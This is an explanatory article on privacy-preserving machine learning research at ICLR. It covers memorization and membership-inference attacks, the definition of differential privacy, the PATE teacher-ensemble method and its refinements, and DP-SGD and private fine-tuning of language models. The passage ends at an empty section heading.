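# Privacy-preserving machine learning at ICLR, including PATE

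## What a trained model can reveal, and what differential privacy limits

Privacy-preserving machine learning is the study of how to train a model on sensitive records, such as medical histories or private messages, without exposing those records through the trained model. Training adjusts a model's parameters, often millions of numbers, until its outputs fit the examples. The parameters can retain information about a single example, and someone who can download the model, or merely query it, may be able to recover some of that information.

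The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is a yearly research conference on deep learning, the branch of AI that trains neural networks with many layers. *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (Papernot, Abadi and colleagues, 2016) won one of ICLR's three best paper awards in 2017. It introduced PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), a way to train a public model on noisy votes from models trained on private data.

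### What a network has room to store

Another of the three winners bears on the problem, though its subject was not privacy. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) asked why large neural networks do well on examples outside their training data. They took CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced the true labels with random ones. Then they trained ordinary image classifiers on it without changing the usual settings. The classifiers learned to reproduce the random labels of essentially all the training pictures. On new pictures they scored about 10%, which is chance, since there was no pattern to learn. On ImageNet, which has over a million pictures in 1,000 classes, the network reproduced 95.20% of the random labels.

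When labels are random, no general pattern connects a picture to its class. A network that still gives the assigned label for tens of thousands of pictures must contain information about those particular pictures in its parameters. Zhang and colleagues write that the capacity of these networks is "sufficient for memorizing the entire data set".

That result concerns capacity, and it doesn't prove that a network trained on true labels stores everything it could. But in an experiment closer to ordinary data, the same paper randomized only a fraction of the labels. The networks fitted all the training pictures, including those with wrong labels, and still learned the real pattern from the rest. Hospital records are plausibly somewhat similar, in that most are regular but some patients have a combination of diagnoses that fits no pattern. Those are the patients whose records a network would have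 to store individually, and they also have the most to lose if their records are revealed.

A developer can't infer that a model has kept no individual records from a good test score, or from having used standard remedies against fitting the training set too closely. With true labels, one of the CIFAR10 networks reached 89% accuracy on new pictures while fitting 100% of its training set. Weight decay, one of the standard remedies, stopped one type of network from learning the random labels, but others could still learn them perfectly.

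### Attacks on a finished model

Memorization here means that a model retains details of individual training examples, beyond the general pattern its developers wanted it to learn. Attackers can exploit it in two main ways.

In a membership inference attack, an attacker who has a record tries to determine whether it was in a model's training data. If a clinic trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, learning that someone's record was in the training set reveals their diagnosis. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, showed how to carry out the attack using only a model's predictions. They trained "shadow" models to imitate the target model, using data they controlled, so they knew which records each shadow model had trained on. They used the shadow models' confidence scores to train a classifier that predicts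 whether a record was in a model's training data, then applied it to the target. Against models that Google's and Amazon's commercial services had built from 10,000 retail records, the median accuracy was 94% and 74% respectively, where guessing gives 50%. On Texas hospital discharge data, it was above 70%.

An extraction attack recovers training examples from a model, but a model can also reveal them without an attack. Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024), in *Differential Privacy*, describe how a chatbot made by the South Korean company Scatter Lab repeated private conversations from its training data to users, although the company had tried to remove personal details.

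One of the best-known early attacks falls somewhere between these categories. In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (2015), Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart attacked face recognition models that return a name and a confidence score for each photograph. Their attacker knows a person's name but has no picture of them. The attack repeatedly adjusts the pixels of an input image to raise the model's confidence in that name, until a face appears. The researchers then asked online workers to use the resulting image to pick the person out of a line-up. For the simplest of the three models, workers succeeded more than 80% of the time on average, and the most skilled workers succeeded close to 95% of the time. The other two models produced worse pictures, but workers still did far better than guessing.

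Papernot and colleagues cite this work on model inversion as revealing individual faces from the training data. Shokri and colleagues more carefully say that the technique produces features typical of a class, not an actual training record. In a face recognition model, each class is one person, so these features make up that person's face. The harm is real, but the picture is a composite, so the attack isn't extraction in the strict sense.

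Fredrikson and colleagues also found that rounding the confidence scores drastically weakened their attack, but they didn't test whether an attacker could adapt. In general, defences of this kind are designed to block known attacks and don't guarantee protection against new ones.

### The definition of differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the output, whatever an attacker later does with that output. In *Differential Privacy*, the 2006 paper that named the idea, Dwork began with a goal that Tore Dalenius had set out in 1977: nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from a database that they couldn't learn without it. Dwork proved that this goal is impossible to achieve.

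Fioretto and colleagues give the example of Rick, a smoker who takes part in a study that finds smoking causes cancer. His insurer then raises his premium. The study has harmed Rick, but it would have reached the same finding and done the same harm if he had not taken part. Dwork therefore proposed measuring only the extra risk that a person takes on by being in the data.

Formally, a randomized algorithm M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

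Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

In machine learning, M is usually the whole training procedure and its output is the finished model. Neighbouring datasets differ in one record, so D might contain Rick's record and D′ lack it. S can be any set of outputs, such as all the models from which an attacker would conclude that Rick was in the data. The inequality means that adding Rick's record can multiply the probability of producing such a model by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. The same limit applies to removing the record, since D and D′ can swap places.

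Because ε sits in an exponent, modest-looking differences in it are large. On MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, Papernot and colleagues reported ε = 2.04 for PATE, against ε = 8 for earlier work that added noise during training. The first permits a probability ratio of about 7.7 and the second a ratio of about 3,000. One can also translate the ratio into what an attacker may come to believe. An attacker who starts out 50% sure that a record was in the training data can, with δ set to zero, become at most this sure after seeing the model:

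| ε | Largest permitted ratio (e^ε) | Attacker's greatest certainty, from a 50% start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 2.04 | 7.7 | 88% |
| 8 | about 3,000 | 99.97% |

These are worst-case limits on leakage, not measurements of it. They have to hold for the most unusual record anyone could put in the dataset, and against an attacker who has unlimited computing power and knows exactly how the algorithm works. A model with ε = 8 may leak very little in practice, even though the guarantee doesn't rule out much.

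*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023; final version 2025), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes ε ≤ 1 as a conservative setting that gives strong protection in most cases. Many real deployments use values between 1 and 20. Experiments have shown that protection at the upper end of that range is not always meaningful, though this seems to depend heavily on the situation. By this standard, PATE's ε of 2.04 is respectable but not strict.

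Even a small allowance δ can let an algorithm expose whole records. An algorithm that publishes each record in full with probability δ, and otherwise outputs nothing, satisfies the definition with ε = 0. Yet on a dataset of N records, it exposes N × δ people on average. Fioretto and colleagues therefore advise a negligible δ, often much smaller than 1/N. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so 1/N is about 0.000017. Both MNIST results above use δ = 0.00001, which is smaller than 1/N but not much smaller.

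The protection also depends on what counts as one record. Papernot and colleagues define neighbouring datasets as differing by one training example, but a person may have contributed several. For a group of k records, the limit loosens to k × ε (again with δ at zero). At ε = 2.04, the permitted ratio for someone with two examples in the data is about 59 instead of 7.7. This matters for the face recognition attack, because a model that learns to recognize a person normally trains on several photographs of them. A guarantee for each photograph would protect the person less than it appears to. To protect the person fully, the developer would have to define neighbouring datasets as differing in everything that one person contributed.

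### Why costs add up, and how much noise to add

Fioretto and colleagues show why exact answers are dangerous. A company with 25 employees announces that their average salary is $500,000. It then hires Rick and announces a new average of $505,000. Neither average alone reveals anyone's salary, but together they reveal that Rick earns $630,000 (26 × $505,000 − 25 × $500,000). If the company had added random noise to each average, nobody could tell how much of the change came from Rick's salary and how much from the noise.

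Repeating a query weakens the protection that noise provides. Someone who can ask for the same noisy average a thousand times can take the mean of the answers, and most of the noise cancels. Each answer therefore uses up some ε, and these amounts add because probabilities multiply. If one record can change the probability of the first answer by a factor of e^ε₁ and that of the second by e^ε₂, it can change the probability of getting both by e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁+ε₂). Ten analyses, each with ε = 0.1, use at most ε = 1 in total.

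For a neural network, the total privacy loss can grow quickly. Papernot and colleagues cite an earlier method with a privacy loss of more than ε = 2 for each of 300,000 model parameters. Adding these up gives a total above 600,000, which amounts to no guarantee. More refined accounting gives tighter totals than addition, and much of the research on private training consists of finding such improvements.

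Further computation on a differentially private result adds no privacy loss, as long as it doesn't use the original records again. A model trained with differential privacy can therefore answer a million user queries without its ε growing.

The noise must be large enough to hide any one record, so its size depends on the query's sensitivity, which is the most that one record can change the answer. Adding or removing one person changes a count by at most 1. One person can shift the average age of 10,000 people, all aged between 0 and 100, by at most 0.01 years. A common method draws noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and falls off exponentially on both sides. Its width is set to the sensitivity divided by ε. Changing the true answer by the full sensitivity then shifts the curve by ε widths, which changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition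 requires.

In the age example with ε = 0.5, the noisy average is within about 0.06 years of the true one 95% of the time. With 100 people instead of 10,000, that margin grows to about 6 years, because the same privacy guarantee requires more noise in the average when the group is smaller.

Training a neural network is a much harder case than averaging ages, because no simple formula gives the effect of one record on millions of parameters, and that effect can be large. Private training methods must therefore limit this effect before they add noise. PATE lets each record influence only one vote among many, and methods based on noisy gradients cap each example's contribution to a training step.

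### What encryption and federated learning leave open

People often group differential privacy with encryption and federated learning, which solve a different problem. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading data in storage or in transit, and some forms allow computation on data that stays encrypted. Federated learning keeps data on users' own devices, which train locally and send only model updates to a central server. NIST's 2024 guide *Protecting Trained Models in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* classifies techniques that protect data during training as input privacy. It calls differential privacy the strongest known form of output privacy, which limits what anyone can learn about individuals from the trained model.

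Suppose a group of hospitals trains a model under perfect encryption, so that no hospital sees another's records. If the computation is correct, they get the same model they would have got by pooling their records openly. Encryption therefore doesn't reduce what the model memorizes or how well membership inference works on it.

Federated learning has this problem too, and it can also leak data during training. Fioretto and colleagues note that the updates devices send can contain enough information to reconstruct a user's data. A common response is secure aggregation, a protocol that shows the server only the sum of many updates. *Secure Aggregation Is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks* challenges the assumption that summing gives enough protection, using an attack in which the server tries to tell which of two possible updates a user submitted.

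Differential privacy limits what a released result reveals, but it doesn't protect the raw database from theft. Near and Darais warn that such a breach completely nullifies the guarantee. A careful system therefore needs to protect both the raw data and the released results. In federated learning, the two kinds of protection can work together. Each participant adds a little noise to its own update before the server combines the updates, and the total noise is enough to make the final model differentially private.

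## How PATE works: private teachers, noisy votes and a public student

PATE provides output privacy without changing how anyone trains a neural network. Ordinary models, called the teachers, learn from the sensitive records and stay secret. The released model, called the student, learns from public inputs and a limited number of labels that the teachers choose by noisy vote.

### From private records to a released model

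Papernot and colleagues tested PATE mainly on MNIST and SVHN, a set of house numbers from Street View photographs. They split each training set into 250 non-overlapping parts and trained one teacher on each. An MNIST teacher gets only about 240 images, and the average teacher classified 83.86% of new digits correctly. This step includes no privacy protection, so a teacher may well memorize its whole share.

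Given a new image, each teacher votes for a class. If 200 of the 250 vote for "7", no single record decides the result, because each record belongs to one teacher and can change only one vote. In a near tie, however, one vote can change the winner. The aggregator therefore adds random noise to every count and reveals only the top class:

answer = the class j with the largest n_j + Lap(1/γ)

Here n_j is the number of votes for class j, and Lap(1/γ) is a fresh draw of Laplace noise with scale 1/γ. A smaller γ adds more noise, which increases privacy but also produces more wrong labels. (An early sentence in the paper reverses this, but the later analysis is correct.) The main experiments used γ = 0.05, so the noise had a scale of 20 votes. Even so, the class with the highest noisy count was correct for 93.18% of MNIST images and 87.79% of SVHN images, well above the average teacher's accuracy.

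If the public queried this ensemble directly, every answer would add to the privacy loss, so the service would have to shut down after a limited number of queries. The teachers' parameters would also be unprotected if someone obtained them. Releasing a student solves both problems, because its privacy loss depends only on how many labels the teachers supplied during its training. Users can query the student any number of times or inspect its parameters without adding to that loss.

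Each label from the teachers adds to the privacy loss, so the student has to learn from very few. For MNIST it had 9,000 images, of which the teachers labelled only 100. Papernot and colleagues used a generative adversarial network, in which a second network produces fake images, so that the student could also learn from the unlabelled ones. The student sorts images into the ten digits plus an eleventh class for fakes. An unlabelled real image is still informative because it must belong to one of the ten digit classes.

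This student reached 98.00% accuracy, higher than that of the labels it learned from. Papernot and colleagues caution that the technique may work less well on data such as medical records, where the categories are less visually distinct. They also tried revealing the teachers' full vote distribution instead of only the winner, but the small gain in accuracy didn't justify the extra privacy loss.

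### What each answer costs

When a record changes a vote, one count falls by 1 and another rises by 1. Each of those changes can alter the probability of an answer by a factor of at most e^γ. Each answer is therefore (2γ, 0)-differentially private, which means ε = 0.1 when γ = 0.05. (The paper's experimental section gives 0.05 per query, which doesn't match its own theorem.)

Adding up ε over 100 answers gives a total of 10. A standard composition theorem, which allows a small δ, lowers that to about 5.80. For the 1,000 answers used on SVHN, the same theorem gives about 26.

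These totals charge every query as if the vote were close. Papernot and colleagues instead used a data-dependent analysis, which charges less when the teachers strongly agree. It relies on the moments accountant, a method that Abadi and colleagues had introduced in 2016 for DP-SGD. For any output, the privacy loss is the logarithm of its probability under dataset D divided by its probability under the neighbouring dataset D′. The output is random, so the loss is too. The accountant tracks

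α(l) = log E[exp(l × privacy loss)]

where E means the average over the algorithm's random outputs and l is called the order. Higher orders give more weight to rare outputs that reveal a lot. The moments of successive answers add up, and the total converts back into an ordinary guarantee:

ε = (α(l) + ln(1/δ)) / l

The developer can use whichever order gives the smallest ε.

Whatever the votes, one answer's moment is at most 2γ²l(l+1). A better bound is available when one class is far ahead. Let q be an upper limit on the probability that any other class wins. The proof treats the leader and its rivals separately. The rivals together win with probability at most q, and one record can change each rival's chance by a factor of at most e^(2γ). The leader wins with probability close to 1 on either dataset, so seeing it win reveals very little. Combining the two parts gives

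α(l) ≤ log[(1 − q) × ((1 − q)/(1 − e^(2γ)q))^l + q × e^(2γl)]

which falls to zero as q does. To find q, Papernot and colleagues calculated the chance that noise overturns each rival's deficit and added these chances together. A rival that trails by g votes contributes (2 + γg)/(4e^(γg)).

Suppose the votes are 200, 30, 20 and seven zeros. The other classes trail by 170, 180 and 200 votes, and with γ = 0.05 their chances of winning add up to q ≈ 0.0018. At order 8, the general bound for this answer is 2 × 0.05² × 8 × 9 = 0.36, while the data-dependent bound is about 0.004, roughly a hundredth as large.

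If the votes are instead 100, 90, 60 and seven zeros, the runner-up trails by only 10 votes, half the scale of the noise, and q rises to about 0.60. The better bound applies only when q is below 0.475, so the privacy bound for this query returns to 0.36.

For the 100 MNIST answers, this analysis gave ε = 2.04 instead of 5.80. Much of the 2.04 comes from the formula that converts moments to ε. Papernot and colleagues computed moments only up to order 8, so with δ = 0.00001 the formula adds at least ln(1/δ)/8 = 1.44, even for answers that reveal nothing.

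### The 2017 results

The MNIST student reached 98.00% accuracy, compared with 99.18% for a model trained on all the private data without protection. The earlier DP-SGD result was 97% at ε = 8. Comparing the student with DP-SGD somewhat favours PATE, because the DP-SGD work started from a weaker non-private model and didn't need 9,000 public images. Using 1,000 labels instead of 100 weakened PATE's privacy guarantee, raising ε to 8.03, and increased accuracy to 98.10%, or one more correct answer on the 1,000-image test set.

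On SVHN, which was harder, the student reached 90.66% accuracy with 1,000 labels at ε = 8.19, compared with 92.80% without privacy. With 500 labels, ε fell to 5.04 and accuracy to 82.72%.

Papernot and colleagues also tested PATE on hospital records of diabetic patients, using decision-tree models to predict who would return within 30 days. The student scored 93.94% at ε = 1.44, about the same as the non-private model's 93.81%. This is some evidence that the method works on data other than images, though the task had only two classes.

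### Refusing expensive questions

In *Scalable Private Learning with PATE*, Papernot, Song and colleagues (2018) applied PATE to a much messier dataset, Glyph, which has about 65 million training images of characters in 150 classes. Some classes are five times as common as others, and at least 10% of the labels are wrong. They trained 5,000 teachers and changed the voting procedure in three ways.

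They first replaced Laplace noise with Gaussian noise, which produces extreme values far less often. A class that trails the leader by four times the noise scale has a 2.7% chance of winning under Laplace noise and 0.23% under Gaussian noise, according to the two papers' formulas. (The 2018 paper's illustration gives about one in 10 million for the Gaussian case, because it omits a factor of 4 in the exponent.) At eight times the scale, the chances are about 0.08% and less than one in 100 million. The difference matters more with 150 classes, since any of the 149 trailing classes could receive an extreme draw.

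Gaussian noise can't satisfy differential privacy with δ = 0, so the researchers did their accounting in Rényi differential privacy. An algorithm satisfies this definition at order λ with bound ε if, for all neighbouring datasets,

1/(λ − 1) × log E[(Pr[M(D) = x] / Pr[M(D′) = x])^(λ − 1)] ≤ ε

where x is an output drawn from M(D). The left side is the moment of order λ − 1, divided by λ − 1. Costs at the same order again add up, and adding ln(1/δ)/(λ − 1) to the total converts it to an ordinary ε. An answer with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ costs at most λ/σ², and again less when the teachers agree.

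The advantage of Gaussian noise may be small on easier tasks. *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian* (Rinberg, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) reused the 2017 vote counts for MNIST and SVHN and found that Laplace and Gaussian noise gave nearly the same label accuracy at equal privacy. But the comparison didn't use data-dependent accounting, which gives Gaussian noise an advantage because Gaussian noise changes the winning label less often.

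The second change, Confident-GNMax, lets the aggregator refuse to answer a question. The aggregator first adds noise to the highest vote count. If the result is below a threshold, the student gets no label. Otherwise, the aggregator runs the usual noisy vote with fresh, smaller noise.

The check adds to the privacy loss on every query, so it uses a lot of noise. On MNIST, the noise had a standard deviation of 150 votes for the check and 40 for the answer. By the general bounds, a check then adds about one twenty-eighth as much privacy loss as an answer. The noise also makes the check imprecise. With the threshold at 200, a top count of 200 passes half the time and a top count of 100 passes about a quarter of the time.

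Interactive-GNMax also considers what the student has already learned. It multiplies the student's predicted probability for each class by the number of teachers and subtracts the result from the actual votes. If the largest difference exceeds a threshold after noise is added, the teachers supply a label. If it doesn't and the student's confidence is high, the student's own prediction becomes the label. Using that prediction doesn't require consulting the teachers' votes again, so it adds no privacy loss beyond that of the threshold check.

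Refusing to answer some questions can improve accuracy as well as privacy. When teachers trained on separate data agree on a label, it is usually correct, and no single record had much influence on it. When they split, the winning label is less reliable and the privacy loss is high. The refused questions are therefore mostly ones whose answers would have been poor training data. In some experiments, Papernot and colleagues found that students trained on privately selected labels almost always did better than students trained on the same number of non-private labels. However, teachers can agree on a wrong label if the same error runs through all their data.

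| Task | Voting method | Teacher answers | ε | Student accuracy | Accuracy without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Laplace (2017) | 100 | 2.04 | 98.0% | 99.2% |
| MNIST | Confident-GNMax | 286 | 1.97 | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| SVHN | Laplace (2017) | 1,000 | 8.19 | 90.7% | 92.8% |
| SVHN | Confident-GNMax | 3,098 | 4.96 | 91.6% | 92.8% |
| Adult (income, from census data) | Laplace (2017) | 500 | 2.66 | 83.0% | 85.0% |
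| Adult (income, from census data) | Confident-GNMax | 524 | 1.90 | 83.7% | 85.0% |
| Glyph | Laplace | 4,000 | 4.3 | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Glyph | Confident-GNMax | 10,762 | 2.03 | 75.5% | 82.2% |
| Glyph | Interactive-GNMax, two rounds | 4,341 | 0.837 | 73.2% | 82.2% |

These figures come from the 2018 paper's results table. For Glyph, the paper's text instead gives 73.5% at ε = 1.02 for Confident-GNMax and 10,422 answers for the interactive run. The table is more likely to be right, because the ε of 2.07 calculated in the appendix for the Confident-GNMax run is close to the table's value.

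On SVHN, the student received three times as many labels as in 2017, with little more than half the ε. On Glyph, the interactive run used less than a fifth as much ε as Laplace voting and was slightly more accurate. The interactive run started with a round of Confident-GNMax because an untrained student has no useful predictions to compare with the votes.

Both new Glyph students still fell well short of the non-private model. More labels alone would probably not have closed the gap, since a model trained on 200,000 queries reached only 77%. Papernot and colleagues suspect that the rare classes and wrong labels caused the gap.

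### What PATE requires

PATE needs public inputs that resemble the private ones, and it does not protect the public inputs. In the MNIST and SVHN experiments, the images treated as public came from the same benchmarks as the private ones, so they matched about as closely as possible. A hospital would probably struggle to find unlabelled patient records that were both public and similar to its own.

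PATE also needs a lot of private data. More teachers allow more noise, but each learns from fewer records, and with too many teachers the votes become too inaccurate to use. Each Glyph teacher had about 13,000 images, whereas a clinic with 2,000 patients could give each of 250 teachers the records of only eight. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning*, a 2025 review, lists a later variant that uses nearest neighbours to avoid splitting the data.

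The data-dependent ε is calculated from the private votes, so publishing it could itself leak information. The 2017 paper reported the exact values, though it noted that they should not be revealed. Adding noise scaled to the most that one record could ever change ε would protect it, but that maximum is very large because one record can change a teacher's vote on every query.

The 2018 paper uses smooth sensitivity instead. Most of the actual votes are lopsided, so changing one record usually moves ε very little. Scaling the noise to that small effect would be risky, because the amount of noise could then reveal something about the data. Smooth sensitivity also considers datasets that differ by one or more changes, giving less weight to more distant ones, so the noise level changes only gradually from one dataset to the next. Making ε publishable this way raises it from 0.837 to about 1.00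 (plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.081) for the interactive Glyph run, and from 2.00 to about 2.52 for MNIST. Papernot and colleagues acknowledge that even these figures are somewhat optimistic, because they chose some settings with full view of the private data.

### What repeated questions reveal

The aggregator hides the vote counts, but Wang, Schuster and colleagues (2022), in *In Differential Privacy, There is Truth*, showed how to recover them. Their attacker submits the same input many times. The aggregator adds new noise to the same votes each time, so the winner varies. The attacker records how often each class wins, then searches for vote counts that would produce those frequencies. Within privacy budgets close to those in the table (1.97 for MNIST and 4.96 for SVHN), the attack misplaced on average 11% of the votes on MNIST and 5% on SVHN.

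More noise generally helped the attacker, because it makes the trailing classes win often enough for the attacker to estimate their vote counts. Without noise, the same class wins every time and the attacker learns only which class that is.

Vote counts can be sensitive because teachers tend to disagree about people who are rare in their data. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues trained 250 models to predict income without giving them information about education. They then guessed that anyone the models disagreed about had a PhD. In a test group balanced between PhD holders and others, 75% of those guesses were correct.

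This doesn't break PATE's formal guarantee, which covers the people in the training data. The attack exposes the person described in the query, who may not be in that data. One training record can change only one of the 250 votes, while an 11% error amounts to about 27 votes. The attacker uses only answers whose privacy loss the aggregator has already counted, and further computation on those answers can't weaken the guarantee.

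The attack requires repeated access to the teachers, so someone who has only the released student can't use it. A service that answers queries directly from the teachers is vulnerable. It could store each answer and return the same one every time, but Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker could evade this by altering the input slightly.

Repeating a query can also leak more about the training records. In *Auditing Private Prediction*, Chadha, Jagielski and colleagues (2024) added a mislabelled record to the training data and tried to detect it from PATE's answers. They found negligible leakage when the queries were ordinary inputs of the kind used to train a student, and more when they repeatedly queried the added record. Stronger attacks might find more leakage, but the paper's exact calculation of the privacy loss for particular vote counts was lower than the 2018 data-dependent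 bound, which suggests that PATE's published ε values overstate the real risk.

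## Other private learning methods at ICLR: noisy gradients, synthetic data and prompts

PATE trains its teachers normally and adds noise to their votes. The main alternative, DP-SGD, adds noise during training, so the developer can release the network trained directly on the private records. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) gave the method its standard form. The paper appeared at a security conference, but much of ICLR's later work on private training builds on it.

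### One step of DP-SGD

A neural network learns through many small changes to its parameters. For each example, the training program computes a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that gives the direction in which the error grows fastest. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) averages the gradients of a random batch of examples and moves the parameters a little in the opposite direction. An unusual example can have a very large gradient, and ordinary SGD doesn't limit how far that gradient moves the parameters.

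A DP-SGD step adds that limit:

1. Select each of the N training examples independently with probability q, which gives about L = qN examples.
2. Compute each selected example's gradient g separately and clip it, replacing g with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C). A gradient longer than C shrinks to length C, and a shorter one stays as it is.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divide by L.
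4. Move the parameters against this noisy average.
5. Add the step's privacy cost to a running total.

In one of the MNIST experiments, L was 600, σ was 4 and C was 4 for each layer. One image could shift a layer's average gradient by at most 4/600, or about 0.007, while the noise in each coordinate had a standard deviation of about 0.027. Training still works because the gradients of the images in a batch tend to point in similar directions, and because the noise partly cancels over thousands of steps. Choosing C is a compromise, since a low limit distorts the gradients and a high one requires more noise.

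The random selection in the first step also helps privacy. At q = 0.01, a given record takes part in about one step in a hundred, and an attacker doesn't know which steps. With σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001, the moments accountant gives ε = 1.26 after 10,000 steps, compared with 9.34 from the best earlier theorem.

Compared with PATE, DP-SGD needs no public data and no ensemble, and a single network learns from all the records. Its ε depends on q, σ, δ and the number of steps, not on what the records contain, so publishing it doesn't leak private information, as publishing PATE's data-dependent ε can. But the developer must control the training loop and handle every example's gradient separately, whereas PATE's teachers can be any kind of model. DP-SGD also gets no reduction in ε for easy cases, because every step adds the same privacy loss whether or not any single record mattered to it.

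The first results were modest. On MNIST, Abadi and colleagues reached 95% accuracy at ε = 2, compared with 98.3% without privacy. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, they reached 67% at ε = 2 and 73% at ε = 8, compared with about 80% without privacy. Even to reach those CIFAR-10 figures, they used layers already trained on CIFAR-100, a related dataset that they treated as public.

### Protecting everything a user typed

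The guarantee in those experiments covers one labelled image, but in text one person may contribute thousands of examples and type the same sensitive phrase several times. *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (McMahan, Ramage and colleagues, 2017), presented at ICLR 2018, therefore counts everything one user wrote as a single record.

Their method selects users at random in each round. For each selected user, the program copies the current model, trains the copy on that person's text and records how the parameters changed. It clips this whole change, averages it with those of the other users and adds noise. Because clipping limits each user's entire contribution, ε also applies to that entire contribution.

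They tested it on Reddit posts by 763,430 users, with 1,600 words or word-like units from each. The model was a small network that predicts the next word from a list of 10,000, as a phone keyboard does. Without privacy protection, its first guess was right 17.5% of the time. The private version matched this accuracy at ε = 4.6 and δ = 10⁻⁹ but needed about 60 times as much computation.

Most of that computation came from averaging over 5,000 users per round instead of 100, which reduces the noise required. With only 100, the noise needed for a meaningful privacy guarantee destroyed the model's accuracy.

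The accuracy figure is partly an estimate. Full-size runs took so much computation that McMahan and colleagues trained with 100 users per round, added only the small amount of noise that 5,000 users per round would need, and calculated ε for the larger run. The estimate is reasonable because they had checked that 100 and 1,250 users per round gave almost identical learning curves at equal noise.

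They also report that training on public social media posts instead of real keyboard text lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. In the Reddit test, the privacy protection lowered it by about 0.1 points. If both figures hold in practice, a keyboard company gets a better model by training privately on real keyboard text than by training without privacy protection on public posts. Google did train privately, and *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, 2025) lists its Gboard keyboard among the products that use differential privacy. PATE would have suited this task badly, because the teachers would have to vote among thousands of words.

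The approach works better for organisations with very many users. With 100 million users, a scale that a hospital cannot reach, the same computation would give ε = 1.2.

### Better features for small datasets

In *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*, an ICLR 2021 paper, Tramèr and Boneh (2020) studied what private training can do with an ordinary amount of data. Deep networks normally learn which features of an image matter. Tramèr and Boneh instead extracted features with ScatterNet, a fixed set of mathematical filters that respond to edges and textures. The filters are not trained on the private images, so they add no privacy loss. DP-SGD then only has to train a linear classifier on the filters' output.

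At ε = 3, the linear classifier reached 67.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the best network trained from raw pixels reached 59.2%. A small network on top of the filters did slightly better, at 69.3%. On MNIST, the linear classifier used no public images and matched the 98.5% that PATE had achieved with them at ε = 1.97.

On MNIST, the simple classifier won even though it had more parameters to receive noise, about 40,000 compared with the network's 26,000. Tramèr and Boneh attribute its advantage to faster learning. DP-SGD works best with small steps, which let the noise average out, and their best step size was about a tenth of the best one for training without noise. Each step also uses some of the privacy budget, so the number of steps is limited. A classifier on good features gets close to its final accuracy within that limit, but a network that must learn its own features doesn't.

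Networks trained on raw pixels outperformed the filters only with about ten times as much private data, roughly 500,000 images. The other remedy was to learn the features from public images. Features learned from unlabelled ImageNet images raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 92.7% at ε = 2, close to the 95% they gave without privacy.

At ICLR 2022, Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) took the second route with text in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*. They used a variant of DP-SGD to fine-tune language models that others had trained on web text, such as RoBERTa and GPT-2, on smaller datasets that stood in for private ones. Earlier attempts had performed poorly, and many researchers blamed model size because DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter, so the total noise grows with the number of parameters. But Li and colleagues found that larger pretrained models did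 better. Much of the earlier poor performance came from settings copied from non-private training, and they got better results with much larger batches and larger steps.

They also made the new task resemble the model's pretraining task. To classify film reviews, they had the model fill in the last word of "It is ..." and compared the probabilities of "awesome" and "terrible". This alone raised accuracy by three to five percentage points in private training. The best model reached 93.0% on the film reviews at ε = 3.

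Storing a separate gradient for every example takes too much memory in a large model. Li and colleagues avoided this with "ghost clipping". Clipping requires only the length of each example's gradient, and for the layers that matter most, the program can calculate that length from quantities it already has. If a and g are an example's inputs to a layer and the gradients at the layer's outputs, the squared length is the sum of the elementwise products of aaᵀ and ggᵀ. A second backward pass, with the loss scaled down for each example whose gradient is too long, gives the sum of the clipped gradients. Memory use is close to that of ordinary training.

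Private training lowered quality slightly on some tasks and noticeably on others. When GPT-2 turned tables of restaurant data into sentences, its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human-written text, was 61.5 at ε = 3, 63.2 at ε = 8 and 69.5 without privacy. Training the same network privately from scratch gave 24.2 at ε = 8. In a dialogue task, human raters gave the private model 3.09 at ε = 8 and the non-private one 3.26, a difference within the margin of error.

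### Whether public pretraining data is public

Tramèr worked on both of these papers and then co-wrote a critique of the approach with Kamath and Carlini. *Position* (2022) acknowledges how much pretraining helps. On ImageNet, the best private model without pretraining reached about 39% accuracy at ε = 8, while a model first trained on 4 billion web images reached 86.8% at ε = 1.

Their main objection is that publicly accessible data may still be sensitive. People post contact details for one purpose without expecting them to end up in a language model, and others upload material about them without asking. Private fine-tuning doesn't protect the pretraining data. If the model reveals someone's web data, the developer can only answer that it wasn't in the part of the training data considered worth protecting. Li and colleagues had raised the same concern about their own work and recommended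 selecting public text more carefully.

In their critique, Tramèr and colleagues also question the benchmarks. Every class in CIFAR-10 also appears in ImageNet, so a model pretrained on ImageNet has already seen many images of the same kinds of objects before private training begins. This applies to Tramèr and Boneh's 92.7% result. Medical records may resemble public data much less, and the critique cites a large web-trained model that scored 59.6% on a medical image test without fine-tuning, slightly better than guessing. Tramèr and colleagues add that the largest models don't fit on a user's device, so people would have to send private data to a cloud service to use them.

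These criticisms don't invalidate the formal guarantee for the fine-tuning data, but the objection to calling the whole model private seems right. The benchmark criticism is harder to settle because fine-tuning only sometimes closes the gap on unfamiliar data.

### What choosing the settings reveals

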